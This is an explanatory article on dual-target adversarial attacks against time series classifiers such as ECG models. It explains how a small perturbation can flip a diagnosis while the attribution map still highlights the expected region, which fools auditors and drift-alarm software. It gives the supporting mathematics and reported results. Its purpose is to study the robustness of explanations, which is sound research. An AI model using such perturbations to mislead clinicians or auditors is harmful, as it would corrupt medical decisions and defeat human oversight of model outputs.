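# Manipulated explanations of time series classifiers: how an explanation can stay plausible while the prediction is changed

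## Time series explanations and what it means to separate them from predictions

A time series classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a sequence of measurements over time, such as a heartbeat recording, motion sensor signals from a wrist, or readings from a boiler. These networks contain too many numbers for anyone to find the reason for a label by reading them, so engineers often add an explainer, a method that scores how much each moment of the signal mattered to the label. The scores form an attribution map, which software typically draws as a coloured band over the signal. An auditor, anyone who checks the system's decisions, can then compare the band with what they know about such signals. Research on manipulated explanations examines how deliberate changes to the signal affect this check.

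In an electrocardiogram (ECG) of a single heartbeat, the tall, narrow spike is the QRS complex, the electrical activity that triggers contraction of the heart's main chambers. Cardiologists look there for several disorders. Suppose a classifier labels a beat normal and the map highlights the spike. Someone then adds a small disturbance to the recording, and the classifier labels the beat abnormal while the map still highlights the same stretch. An auditor who treats steady highlighting as a sign of a sound decision would accept the false alarm.

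*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case close to this one and reports similar results on several data sets. The classifier correctly labelled an ECG sample normal. After the attack, it labelled the sample abnormal, and the attribution map concentrated on a band that the attackers had picked beforehand. They chose the band themselves because the annotations in that data set mark no region as the reason for calling a beat normal. For left and right bundle branch block, two disorders in which the electrical signal reaches one side of the heart late, the annotations mark the QRS complex.

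### Signals and maps as arrays

Write a signal as an array $X$ with $T$ rows, one for each time step, and $D$ columns, one for each channel. The ECG beats in these experiments have 360 time steps and one channel. A data set of human activities from wearable sensors has 600 time steps and 17 channels, which makes 10,200 values per signal. The classifier is a function

$$f: \mathbb{R}^{T \times D} \to \mathbb{R}^{|C|}$$

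that turns the array into one score for each of the $|C|$ possible labels, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The explainer is another function of the same signal, and its output, the attribution map, is an array of the same shape as $X$. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, define the map by its ordering: if one entry has a higher score than another, the value at that time and channel mattered more.

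### How explainers produce a map

Integrated Gradients compares the signal with a baseline, a second signal that stands for the absence of information and is often a flat line of zeros. The method moves from the baseline to the real signal along a straight line. At each point on the way it computes the gradient, which is how fast the classifier's score for the label rises when one value rises slightly. It averages those gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that the value travelled. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, give the formula for a signal $x$ and a baseline $\hat{x}$ as

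$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\hat{x} + s(x-\hat{x})} ds$$

where $f$ is now the score for a single label and $i$ runs over the entries of the array. The resulting scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$, a property known as completeness.

Suppose a signal has two time steps, with values 2 and 3, and the classifier's score is their product, 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for the first value averages 1.5 along the straight line from the baseline to the signal. Multiplying that by the change in the value, 2, gives an attribution of 3. The second value also gets 3, so the two add up to 6. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, the score there is still 0 and the attributions must still add up to 6. But the first value is now equal to its baseline, so it gets 0 and the second gets 6. Changing the baseline has changed the attribution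 map without changing the signal or the classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on some such choice, and that researchers should report it with the map.

A further difficulty with signals is that a map over time steps can be correct by its own definition without helping an auditor understand the classifier. Kechris and colleagues built a small classifier by hand to separate slow waves (around 1 Hz) from fast ones (around 4 Hz). It used one filter for each, so they knew exactly how it worked. Integrated Gradients over time steps highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, from which hardly anyone could guess that frequency decided the label. When they applied the method to the frequency components instead, it highlighted the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component.

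Perturbation methods are more direct. They cover part of the signal, run the classifier again and score that part by how far the output moves. Dynamask and Extrmask, two methods for time series, instead search for a mask such that altering everything outside it has little effect on the output. Both approaches replace parts of the signal with values such as zeros, averages or random noise, which can produce signals unlike anything in the training data, such as a heartbeat with a flat line where the spike belongs. The output may then move because evidence is missing or because the signal is strange. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, regard evaluations on such signals as unreliable for this reason.

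TimeX, the explainer of Queen and colleagues, learns its masks with two extra networks. The first, a mask generator, takes a signal and returns the probability of keeping each value, for every time step and channel. These probabilities are the attribution map. The second is a copy of the classifier whose weights can change during training, while the original stays frozen and never receives masked signals.

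A round of training runs like this. The generator produces probabilities for a batch of signals, and the procedure draws a mask of zeros and ones from them. Where the mask is one, the signal keeps its value. Where it is zero, the procedure usually substitutes noise with the mean and variance typical of that position (for some network designs it blocks the network's attention to that position instead). The copy processes the masked signals, the original processes the full ones, and training adjusts the generator and the copy to reduce a loss. The main term of the loss concerns embeddings, the internal vectors into which a network turns its inputs:

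$$L_{MBC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(D(z_i, z_j) - D(z^E_i, z^E_j)\right)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the original network's embedding of signal $i$, $z^E_i$ is the copy's embedding of the masked version, $D$ measures how similar two embeddings are, and $N$ is the number of signals in the batch. If two heartbeats lie close together in the original network, their masked versions should lie close together in the copy. A similar term compares the label outputs. Two more terms act on the mask. One pulls the probabilities towards a preset rate, and the other penalises jumps between neighbouring time steps, so that the map forms connected stretches instead of scattered points.

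Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, raised two objections to this design. Making the copy requires full access to the classifier, which many users lack. And because the copy learns alongside the generator, the two can settle on a code. A mask that keeps the first value of every normal beat and the last value of every abnormal one would let the copy recover the label perfectly, and it would explain nothing. TimeX++ therefore drops the copy. A second network takes the signal and the mask and produces a complete new signal, which goes to the original, unaltered classifier. The total loss is

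$$L = L_{LC} + \alpha L_M + \beta\,(L_{KL} + L_{dr})$$

The term $L_{LC}$ is small when the classifier gives the new signal the same output as the real one. $L_M$ keeps the mask near its preset rate and in connected stretches. $L_{KL}$ keeps the distribution of new signals close to that of the real data, and $L_{dr}$ keeps each new signal close to the version padded with noise. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights.

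Zheng and colleagues have since extended TimeX++ to produce counterfactuals, which are altered signals that show what would have led to a different label. They added a term that discourages changes outside the mask, because an unconstrained search for such a signal tends to produce meaningless noise like that an attacker would use.

After training, the mask generator alone produces the map for a new signal, while the classifier produces the label. The two networks have separate weights, and the mask generator does not use the label to compute the map.

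### Four combinations of prediction and explanation

An altered signal can leave the prediction as it was or change it, and the same goes for the explanation.

| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction kept** | No visible effect | Right label with misleading reasons; deceives people who act on the reasons |
| **Prediction changed** | Wrong label with the old reasons; deceives people and monitoring software that watch for a shift in the map | Wrong label with new reasons; can deceive people who only ask whether the map suits the label |

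The two mixed cases have received most of the attention. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists both in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. Researchers score them by measuring either how far the attacked output is from its original or its target, or what share of attacks pass a fixed threshold. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also distinguishes attacks that alter the input from attacks that retrain the model so that its explanations mislead while its accuracy holds up. Doctoring a heartbeat recording is an attack on the input because it leaves the classifier and the explainer unchanged.

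Which manipulation fools a person depends on what that person checks. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) analysed the possibilities by argument, without testing them on real users. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the manipulation misleads people who act on the explanation, such as a loan applicant who is told of the wrong defect in their request and corrects it, or a doctor who chooses a treatment based on the highlighted region.

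When both the prediction and the explanation change, a new map that suits the new label seems to support the mistake. A user with moderate knowledge and no earlier map for comparison may well accept the wrong label, but an auditor who kept the earlier map would see that it had changed. Prediction-only attacks, which target the label without controlling the explanation, usually change both, and often produce a map that suits no label.

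In the heartbeat case, the prediction changes while the explanation stays the same. This deceives an auditor who compares the new map with an earlier one, and it evades software that raises an alarm when maps drift. It should work less well on an expert who reads the label and the map together, since the old explanation may not fit the new label. Vadillo and colleagues expect a real expert to notice a wrong label, so the attacker can only exploit ambiguous cases, where one explanation suits both the old label and the new one. Left and right bundle branch block are such a case. Both show in the QRS complex, so a map that highlights it fits either diagnosis and need not change when the label switches from one to the other. The expert would have to check the trace itself to detect the switch.

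Some systems, such as self-driving cars, decide too fast for anyone to look at an explanation first. Vadillo and colleagues note that the explanation then offers no protection at the moment of decision, and that an attacker only needs to change the label.

### Plausible, faithful, stable

An explanation can be good in several senses, and the heartbeat case works by trading on the confusion between them.

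Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to an expert in the field. A map that highlights the QRS complex on a beat labelled "left bundle branch block" is plausible because a cardiologist would point to the same place. It would be equally plausible even if the classifier had relied on the hum of the machine that recorded most of the diseased hearts. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of plausibility. A person may agree with an explanation as an account of the signal, or may find that it fits the classifier's label. An attack can preserve one kind of agreement and lose the other.

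Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on. If a poor classifier averages only the last ten values of the recording, a map that marks those ten values is perfectly faithful, though it would not convince a cardiologist. Liu and colleagues' statement of the task requires the highlighted part of the signal to account for the model's output, whether or not that output matches the true label.

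Stability is how little the map changes when the input changes. If every value of a recording shifts by a thousandth of its size and the map stays almost the same, the explainer is stable for that change. But an explainer that always marks the middle third of the signal is perfectly stable, and if the recordings centre each beat on its spike, its maps will also look plausible, even though they carry no information about the classifier.

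An auditor can judge stability and plausibility by looking at the explanations, but has to experiment on the classifier to judge faithfulness.

### The dual-target problem

A dual-target attack aims at a chosen label and a chosen explanation together. Wang and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\tilde{X}}\; d\big(H(\tilde{X}),\, A'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{X}) = y', \quad \|X - \tilde{X}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

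$X$ is the original signal and $\tilde{X}$ the altered one. $H$ is the explainer, and $A'$ is the reference explanation, the map the auditor expects to see. The function $d$ measures how far apart two maps are, for instance by the average squared difference between their entries. The first constraint requires the classifier to give the altered signal the chosen label $y'$. Here $f$ stands for the predicted label instead of the scores. The second constraint sets the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any single value.

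A prediction-only attack uses the same chosen label and budget but places no requirement on the explanation. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the signal in small steps towards the chosen label and trims the result back into the budget after each step.

When experts or the makers of a synthetic data set have marked the decisive region, Wang and colleagues use that region as the reference explanation. This corresponds to an auditor who knows which region is decisive, and the attack may then have to move the explainer's map to a region it did not highlight before. When no region has been marked, they use the top tenth of the explainer's own map of the unaltered signal, which corresponds to an auditor who watches for drift.

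Wang and colleagues let the attacker change each value in a signal by up to 10 percent of that signal's range. A beat whose values run from −0.5 to 1.5 millivolts has a range of 2 millivolts, so each value can move by up to 0.2 millivolts, and all 360 can change at once. This limits the size of the changes but doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice them.

They also assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the classifier and the explainer completely and can compute the gradients of both. Few outsiders would know a hospital's system that well. The assumption suits a stress test of whether such signals exist at all, but the test doesn't show how easily an outsider could find one.

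### Attack success rate and AUPRC

In practice, an attacker balances the two aims, and some attacks fail to produce the label the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of attacked signals that receive the chosen label. Wang and colleagues attack only signals that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so if 170 of 200 such signals end up with the chosen label, the rate is 0.85.

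Measuring the explanation takes more work, because a map holds graded scores and the reference is a set of marked entries. Pick a threshold $\tau$ and let $S_\tau$ be the entries of the map that score at least $\tau$. With $Q$ for the marked entries of the reference, precision and recall are

$$P(\tau) = \frac{|Q \cap S_\tau|}{|S_\tau|}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{|Q \cap S_\tau|}{|Q|}$$

Precision is the share of highlighted entries that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the map highlights. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under that curve. The usual way to compute it is to add up the precision at each point where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise.

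The example signal has one channel and ten time steps, and the reference marks steps 4, 5 and 6. One map stays concentrated near those steps, while the other has scattered.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated map | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
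| Scattered map | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Take the concentrated map and go down its scores from the top. Step 5 comes first and belongs to the reference, so precision is 1/1. Step 4 comes next and also belongs, so precision is 2/2. Step 7 does not belong. Step 6 comes fourth, and precision there is 3/4. Each of the three hits raises recall by one third, so

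$$\text{AUPRC} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + 1 + 0.75\right) \approx 0.92$$

In the scattered map, the three marked steps rank second, fifth and ninth by score, so the AUPRC is $\tfrac{1}{3}(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{5} + \tfrac{3}{9}) \approx 0.41$. A map with the same score everywhere would get 0.30, the share of marked steps in the signal. This baseline depends on how much of the signal the reference covers, so raw AUPRCs from different data sets are not directly comparable. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every number in a row of the table would leave it unchanged, although a picture of the map would look paler.

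Unattacked maps also score well below an AUPRC of 1 on real heartbeats. Liu and colleagues used the QRS complex as the reference and found an AUPRC of 0.42 for Integrated Gradients, 0.47 for TimeX and 0.66 for TimeX++. The shortfall could mean that the explainer missed what the classifier used, or that the classifier used something outside the QRS complex. AUPRC can't distinguish between these possibilities because it only measures how well a map matches the reference.

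The attack success rate counts labels, while AUPRC, as Wang and colleagues report it, is an average over maps. The joint success rate, which is the share of individual signals that both received the chosen label and kept the reference explanation, cannot be calculated from these two measures.

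## Mathematical reasons why an explanation and a prediction can move separately

The simplest attribution map for a neural network is its gradient, which gives each value in the signal the slope of the classifier's score with respect to that value. The label depends on the score itself, and either the score or its slope can change without the other.

### Height and slope

Take a signal with only two values and the score

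$$g(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 3$$

with the label "abnormal" whenever the score is above zero. At (0.9, 0.2) the score is −0.1, so the label is "normal". Raise the first value by 0.05 and the score becomes 0.05, which flips the label. The gradient is (3, 1) at both points and at every other point. An auditor who watches the gradient map of a linear model will never see it change, whatever an attacker does to the label.

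Small changes can flip a prediction more easily when the signal is long, because their effects add up. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, the score of a linear model changes by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 360 weights of size 0.01, shifting each value by 0.05 moves the score by 0.18, although each value contributes only 0.0005.

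The opposite happens with the score

$$g(x) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

whose gradient is $(1, \cos(100x_2))$. At $x_2 = 0$ both entries are 1, so the two values look equally important. Move $x_2$ to 0.016 and the score rises by only 0.01, but the second entry drops to about −0.03, effectively zero. The map now credits the first value with everything. Unless the score was within 0.01 of the threshold, the label stays where it was.

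Many real networks combine the two behaviours. Their basic unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so the network is made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, as in the linear model, and jumps at the border between two pieces. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the larger of two numbers, behaves this way. At (1.00, 0.99) its value is 1.00 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) its value is still 1.00 but its gradient is (0, 1), so a change of 0.01 in each input has moved all the importance from one to the other. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives essentially this intuition for why maps are fragile: deep networks have many such borders, and a small change is enough to move a nearby input across one.

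### One map for two labels

Many explainers show only the size of the gradient and drop its sign. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, define gradient saliency in this way, as the absolute gradient of the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. When there are only two classes, the two probabilities add up to one:

$$p_{+}(x) = 1 - p_{-}(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla p_{+}(x) = -\nabla p_{-}(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad |\nabla p_{+}(x)| = |\nabla p_{-}(x)|$$

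The maps for "abnormal" and "normal" are therefore identical. They can show where the classifier is sensitive but not which label that sensitivity favours.

The linear model above becomes a two-class classifier if the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-g})$, turns its score $g$ into a probability of "abnormal". Before the change, that probability is 0.475 and the label is "normal". After the change, the probability is 0.512 and the label is "abnormal". The absolute gradient map for the predicted label is (0.75, 0.25) to two decimals in both cases, so the attacker did not have to do anything extra to preserve the explanation.

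Keeping the sign would reveal this switch, because (−0.75, −0.25) would become (0.75, 0.25). The identity also depends on using probabilities. Ghorbani and colleagues instead take the gradient of the raw class scores, which the network computes before converting them to probabilities, and two raw scores can have unrelated gradients. The identity does not hold for three or more classes. Seizure detection has only two classes, "seizure" and "no seizure", so it is the kind of task that is vulnerable.

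The identity compares two labels for the same signal, but an attack also changes the signal. How far the explanation map then moves depends on how quickly the slope of the score changes as the signal changes.

### Curvature

On a map, contour lines join points of equal height, and the steepest way up runs at right angles to them. When a walker follows a straight contour, the uphill direction stays the same. Where the contour bends sharply, the uphill direction can turn by a right angle within a few steps, even though the walker has neither climbed nor descended.

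The same geometry holds for a classifier. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient stands at right angles to it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this to explain how they could give an image an explanation of their choosing while the network's output hardly moved. They proved that for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, close to each other,

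$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, and $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. The largest principal curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures how sharply the surface bends in the direction where it bends most. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and $\beta$ sets how closely softplus follows ReLU's sharp corner. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, the bends in the surface sharpen into kinks, and the bound goes to infinity.

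The sine model shows how loose the bound can be. As $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.0157, $x_1$ must fall by 0.01 to keep the score constant. The path along the contour is about 0.0191 long and the largest curvature is 100, so the bound is 1.91. The scaled gradient moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (1, 0), a distance of 0.77. This is within the bound, but two vectors of length one can never be more than 2 apart, so a bound of 1.91 rules out almost nothing. A large bound allows large changes in the map but doesn't prove that any occur.

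There is a bigger limitation for the heartbeat case. The theorem follows inputs along a surface of constant score, and an attack that changes the label has to leave that surface. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the restriction with a simpler argument. The gradient can change along a path only as fast as the second derivatives allow. If the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, never has a norm above $H^*$, then for any path of length $L(\gamma)$ from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$

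$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(\tilde{x})\| \;\le\; H^*\, L(\gamma)$$

In the sine model, $H^*$ is 100, so the bound over the step of 0.016 is 1.6, and the map changes by 1.03. In the linear model, $H^*$ is zero, so the bound is zero and the map can't change. The label can still flip, because the inequality doesn't limit how much the score changes.

Low curvature therefore makes it harder to change the explanation while keeping the label, which is the threat that defences based on reducing curvature address. It also helps an attacker who wants a new label with the old gradient map, since the map then changes little on its own. Where curvature is high, the map tends to change with the label, but the attacker also has more room to change it back, or to make it highlight a region that an expert would mark.

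*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) ties the sensitivity of gradient maps to curvature, measured by the input Hessian, as earlier work did, but finds that entropy limits how far maps made from attention weights can move. A transformer, a common type of network, uses these weights to combine the parts of its input, and in the usual design they are positive and add up to one. Entropy measures how evenly they are spread. With two time steps and no restriction, an attack could move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If neither weight can exceed 0.6, the largest possible move is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. Flattening the classifier's score does not in general change the limit on attention weights, and Mehrpanah and colleagues find that methods which steady gradient maps often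 fail to steady attention maps.

TimeX and TimeX++ produce their maps with a mask generator that has its own weights, so the bounds on the classifier's gradient do not apply directly to these maps. How far a map moves depends on the generator's slopes.

### Explainers that capture part of the classifier

Zhang and colleagues proposed another cause, which they called the prediction-interpretation gap. An explainer describes only part of the classifier's behavior, so an attacker can look for input changes that affect the label through the part it leaves out.

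When an auditor checks only part of an explanation map, the prediction can usually change while that part stays fixed. Suppose the classifier's score is $x_1 + x_3$ and the auditor checks only one map entry, which equals $x_1 + x_2$. Raising $x_1$ and $x_3$ by 0.1 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2 and leaves the map entry unchanged. More generally, suppose the auditor checks $k$ map entries for a signal with $d$ values. A small change $\delta$ to the signal changes entry $A_i$ by about $\nabla A_i \cdot \delta$. Keeping all $k$ entries fixed therefore imposes $k$ linear conditions on $\delta$, which leaves at least $d - k$ independent directions. The score changes along some of these directions unless its gradient is a linear combination of the $k$ gradients $\nabla A_i$. If the auditor checks 36 entries for a heartbeat with 360 values, at least 324 independent directions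 remain.

This argument covers only small changes. It doesn't show that the attacker can reach another label within the perturbation budget, or that the unwatched entries will stay low enough for the watched ones to stand out.

Zhang and colleagues tested for a gap between classifier and explainer with ADV², their attack that targets both in image classification. If the two were closely tied, an attacker could not choose a label and an explanation map independently. They therefore picked a random label and, as the target map, a rectangle or circle of random size, angle and position. On a standard image network, the attack produced the chosen label in 99 to 100 percent of cases for all four explainers they tried. The resulting maps were also closer to the random shape than to the original map. The distances below are L1 distances, which add up the absolute differences between entries.

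| Explainer | What it draws on | Distance to the target map | Distance to the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Slope of the class probability | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | Features in the network's last convolutional layer | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | Output when noise replaces parts of the image | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | A second network, trained to predict the map | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Three of the explainers produced maps that kept almost nothing of the original, while the gradient saliency map changed much less. Of the explainers here, RTS is the most similar to TimeX, because once trained it produces its map without using the classifier.

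Experiments with random targets show that someone can change the label and the map separately, but they don't explain why. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each explainer reflects only one aspect of the network, and they support this with a transfer test. They built altered images against one explainer and ran the others on them. An image built to keep the gradient map intact moved that map by only 0.04 but moved the CAM map by 0.24, about as much as the 0.22 that PGD caused without trying to preserve the explanation. Images built against MASK moved the RTS map by 0.74. The explainers evidently do not all reflect the same aspect of the network, but the test only compares them with one another, so it cannot show which part of the classifier each one fails to capture.

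Attribution methods also disagree when there is no attacker. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices such as which baseline to use.

Integrated Gradients is the explainer for which the tie to the prediction is easiest to state, thanks to completeness: its scores add up to $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$. Apply that to the original signal and the altered one, with the same baseline and the same class, and subtract:

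$$\sum_i \big(A_i(\tilde{x}) - A_i(x)\big) = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \big|A_i(\tilde{x}) - A_i(x)\big| \;\ge\; \big|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big|$$

An attack that raises the probability of a class from 0.2 to 0.8 must change the map for that class by at least 0.6 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a close variant, with the original input as the baseline, and say that the attack's two aims fundamentally conflict. They add that this conflict does not prevent effective attacks, because the bound may be loose.

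An attacker could make the 0.6 change in the total hard to notice by spreading it evenly over 360 entries, so that each changes by less than 0.002. Or, if the baseline has probability zero, every entry could become four times as large, which would leave the order of the scores and the AUPRC unchanged. An explainer that rescales its maps to a fixed total would hide this difference entirely. Completeness also ties the total to the probability of only one class at a time. If the explainer switches to the new label after the attack, as it normally would, the old and new maps explain the probabilities of different classes, and their totals can be equal.

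### Why a prediction-only attack scatters the map

The mathematics so far leaves the attacker plenty of freedom, but attacks that target only the prediction usually disturb the explanation too. This is why a drift alarm looks like a sensible safeguard. Theorem 4.1 in Wang and colleagues' paper addresses how this disturbance arises.

Let $d = T \times D$ be the number of values in the signal, and let $\Omega$ be the reference region, a short stretch with $|\Omega|$ entries. The reference explanation $A'$ is 1 or 0 inside $\Omega$ and 0 everywhere else. The attacker takes a single step that ignores the explanation and moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$:

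$$\tilde{X} = X - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_c)$$

The vector $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss for the chosen label, so the step moves each value in the direction that makes that label more likely. Wang and colleagues make three assumptions about the map $A$.

- **Sensitivity.** At least a fraction $\eta$ of the entries outside $\Omega$ respond to such a step, each at an average rate of at least $\gamma$ per unit of $\epsilon$.
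- **Limited curvature.** Along the step, the second-order change in each of these entries is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\epsilon^2$.
- **Quiet background.** Before the attack, each of these entries has an average size of at most $\beta_0$.

Then, for any $\epsilon$ between $4\beta_0/\gamma$ and $\gamma/(2L)$, the expected total attribution outside the region satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \notin \Omega} |A_i(\tilde{X})|\Big] \;\ge\; c\,\epsilon\,(d - |\Omega|), \qquad c = \frac{\eta\gamma}{2}$$

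The proof looks at one responsive entry at a time. A Taylor expansion splits its new value into the old value, a first-order change and a remainder. The first-order change has an average size of at least $\gamma\epsilon$. At worst the other two terms work against it, which leaves

$$\gamma\epsilon - \beta_0 - \tfrac{L}{2}\epsilon^2$$

For $\epsilon$ in the permitted range, each of the two subtracted terms is at most $\gamma\epsilon/4$, so at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ remains. There are at least $\eta(d - |\Omega|)$ such entries, and summing over them gives the bound. The reference explanation is zero outside $\Omega$, so the map's values there count fully toward its total distance from the reference, which therefore has the same lower bound.

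Now put in numbers. A signal with 200 time steps and two channels, the size of one of their synthetic data sets, has $d = 400$. Let the region cover 20 entries, and take $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ for illustration. Then $c = 0.25$ and the bound is

$$0.25 \times 0.1 \times 380 = 9.5$$

The conditions require $\beta_0 \le 0.025$ and $L \le 5$, while a perfect map would put a total of 20 inside the region. The activity recordings have 10,200 values. With a region of 60 and the same constants, the bound is $0.025 \times 10{,}140 = 253.5$, more than four times the 60 that a perfect map would put inside. Each outside entry still averages only 0.025, but there are far more of them. Wang and colleagues call this the high-dimensional paradox. A longer signal gives the attacker more values to perturb, and the same perturbation leaves a larger total attribution outside the region.

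The theorem depends mainly on the sensitivity assumption, which supposes that many entries outside the region react to the step. The proof then counts those entries. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an entry could stay still only if the effects of many input values cancelled exactly, which is improbable in a complicated network. That is reasonable for a typical deep model, but the assumption does not hold for every model. For the gradient map of a linear model, $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

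The growth with $d$ depends on how the explainer scales its maps. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. both normalise each map to sum to 1. The total attribution outside the region therefore can't exceed 1, so $c$ is at most $1/(\epsilon(d - |\Omega|))$. This limit is 0.026 in the example with 400 values, a tenth of the value assumed above, and below 0.001 for the activity recordings. Because the constants can't stay fixed as the signal gets longer, the paradox as stated no longer arises. TimeX and TimeX++ give each entry a probability between 0 and 1 without fixing the total, so the total outside the region can grow with the length of the signal.

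The total attribution outside the region can also be large while the AUPRC stays high. Suppose 190 of the 380 entries outside the region rise to 0.05 each, which exactly meets the bound of 9.5, while the 20 entries inside stay at 0.9. Every entry inside the region still ranks above every entry outside it, so the AUPRC is 1. Only measurements can show whether real attacks scatter attribution enough to change this ranking.

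The theorem concerns one step by an attacker who ignores the explanation. PGD takes many steps, and a dual-target attack takes the map into account when choosing them. The theorem therefore does not prove that an attacker who changes every value slightly while also steering the map must fail. Wang and colleagues use the result to motivate attacks that change only short, connected stretches of the signal.

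### Values that depend on each other over time

Consecutive measurements resemble each other. If one sample of a heartbeat is high, the next probably is too, which makes it harder to tell which of them the model used. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proves that some attribution scores do not distinguish direct influence from mediated influence, which passes through another value.

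Consider a signal with two values, where the later one follows the earlier one with some noise: $X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \text{noise}$. Compare two models:

$$f_1(x) = x_2, \qquad f_2(x) = x_2 - 1.6\,x_1$$

The model $f_1$ never uses the first value, and $f_2$ relies on it heavily. The proof concerns scores that measure how much the average output shifts once the first value is known:

$$\Phi_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\,\big|\,\Big]$$

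If $X_1$ is 1 above its average, the second value is expected to be 0.8 above its average, and so is the output of $f_1$. The expected shift for $f_2$ is $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$. The two shifts are equal in size, so the first value gets the same score in both models, and no threshold can separate $f_2$, which uses it, from $f_1$, which doesn't. The exact tie depends on the coefficient −1.6, but a model that ignores the first value will still give it false credit whenever the two values are correlated and the model uses the second.

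The paper extends this conclusion to SHAP, LIME and several related methods, which are among the most common attribution methods. In its own experiments, however, three of the methods distinguished the two kinds of model. KernelSHAP, which scores a value by adding it to many different combinations of other values, gave the first value 0.00 in a model like $f_1$, which doesn't use it, and 0.42 in one like $f_2$, which does. TimeSHAP, a version for sequences, gave 0.00 and 0.22, and Integrated Gradients gave 0.00 and 0.40. ShapTime failed to distinguish the models and gave the unused value 1.27. FIT and WinIT, which replace a missing value with a realistic substitute, made the opposite error and gave the first value 0.00 even where the model used it. The proof is sound for scores that condition on a single value, but "common attribution methods" is too broad a description of what it covers.

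The models in the paper are forecasters, but the algebra requires only a single output number, so it also applies to a classifier's score for one label. An auditor could then see importance on an early stretch of the signal only because it predicts a later stretch that the classifier uses. An attacker could change the label by altering the later stretch alone. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that most attribution methods measure association, and that interpreting their scores as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose.

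KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods all failed a harder test in the same paper. Remove the noise, so that the second value is always exactly twice the first, and compare $f_1(x) = x_2$ with

$$f_3(x) = 2x_2 - 2x_1$$

The two models give the same output on every signal that can occur, but their gradients are (0, 1) and (−2, 2). The paper counts any credit given to the first value under $f_3$ as an error, on the principle that models that agree on all real data should receive the same explanation.

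That principle is debatable for an auditor worried about manipulation, because an attacker can change the first value without changing the second. The resulting signal never occurs naturally, and $f_3$ will respond to it while $f_1$ will not. So although the gradient of $f_3$ is misleading about how the model handles ordinary signals, it accurately describes how someone could attack the model.

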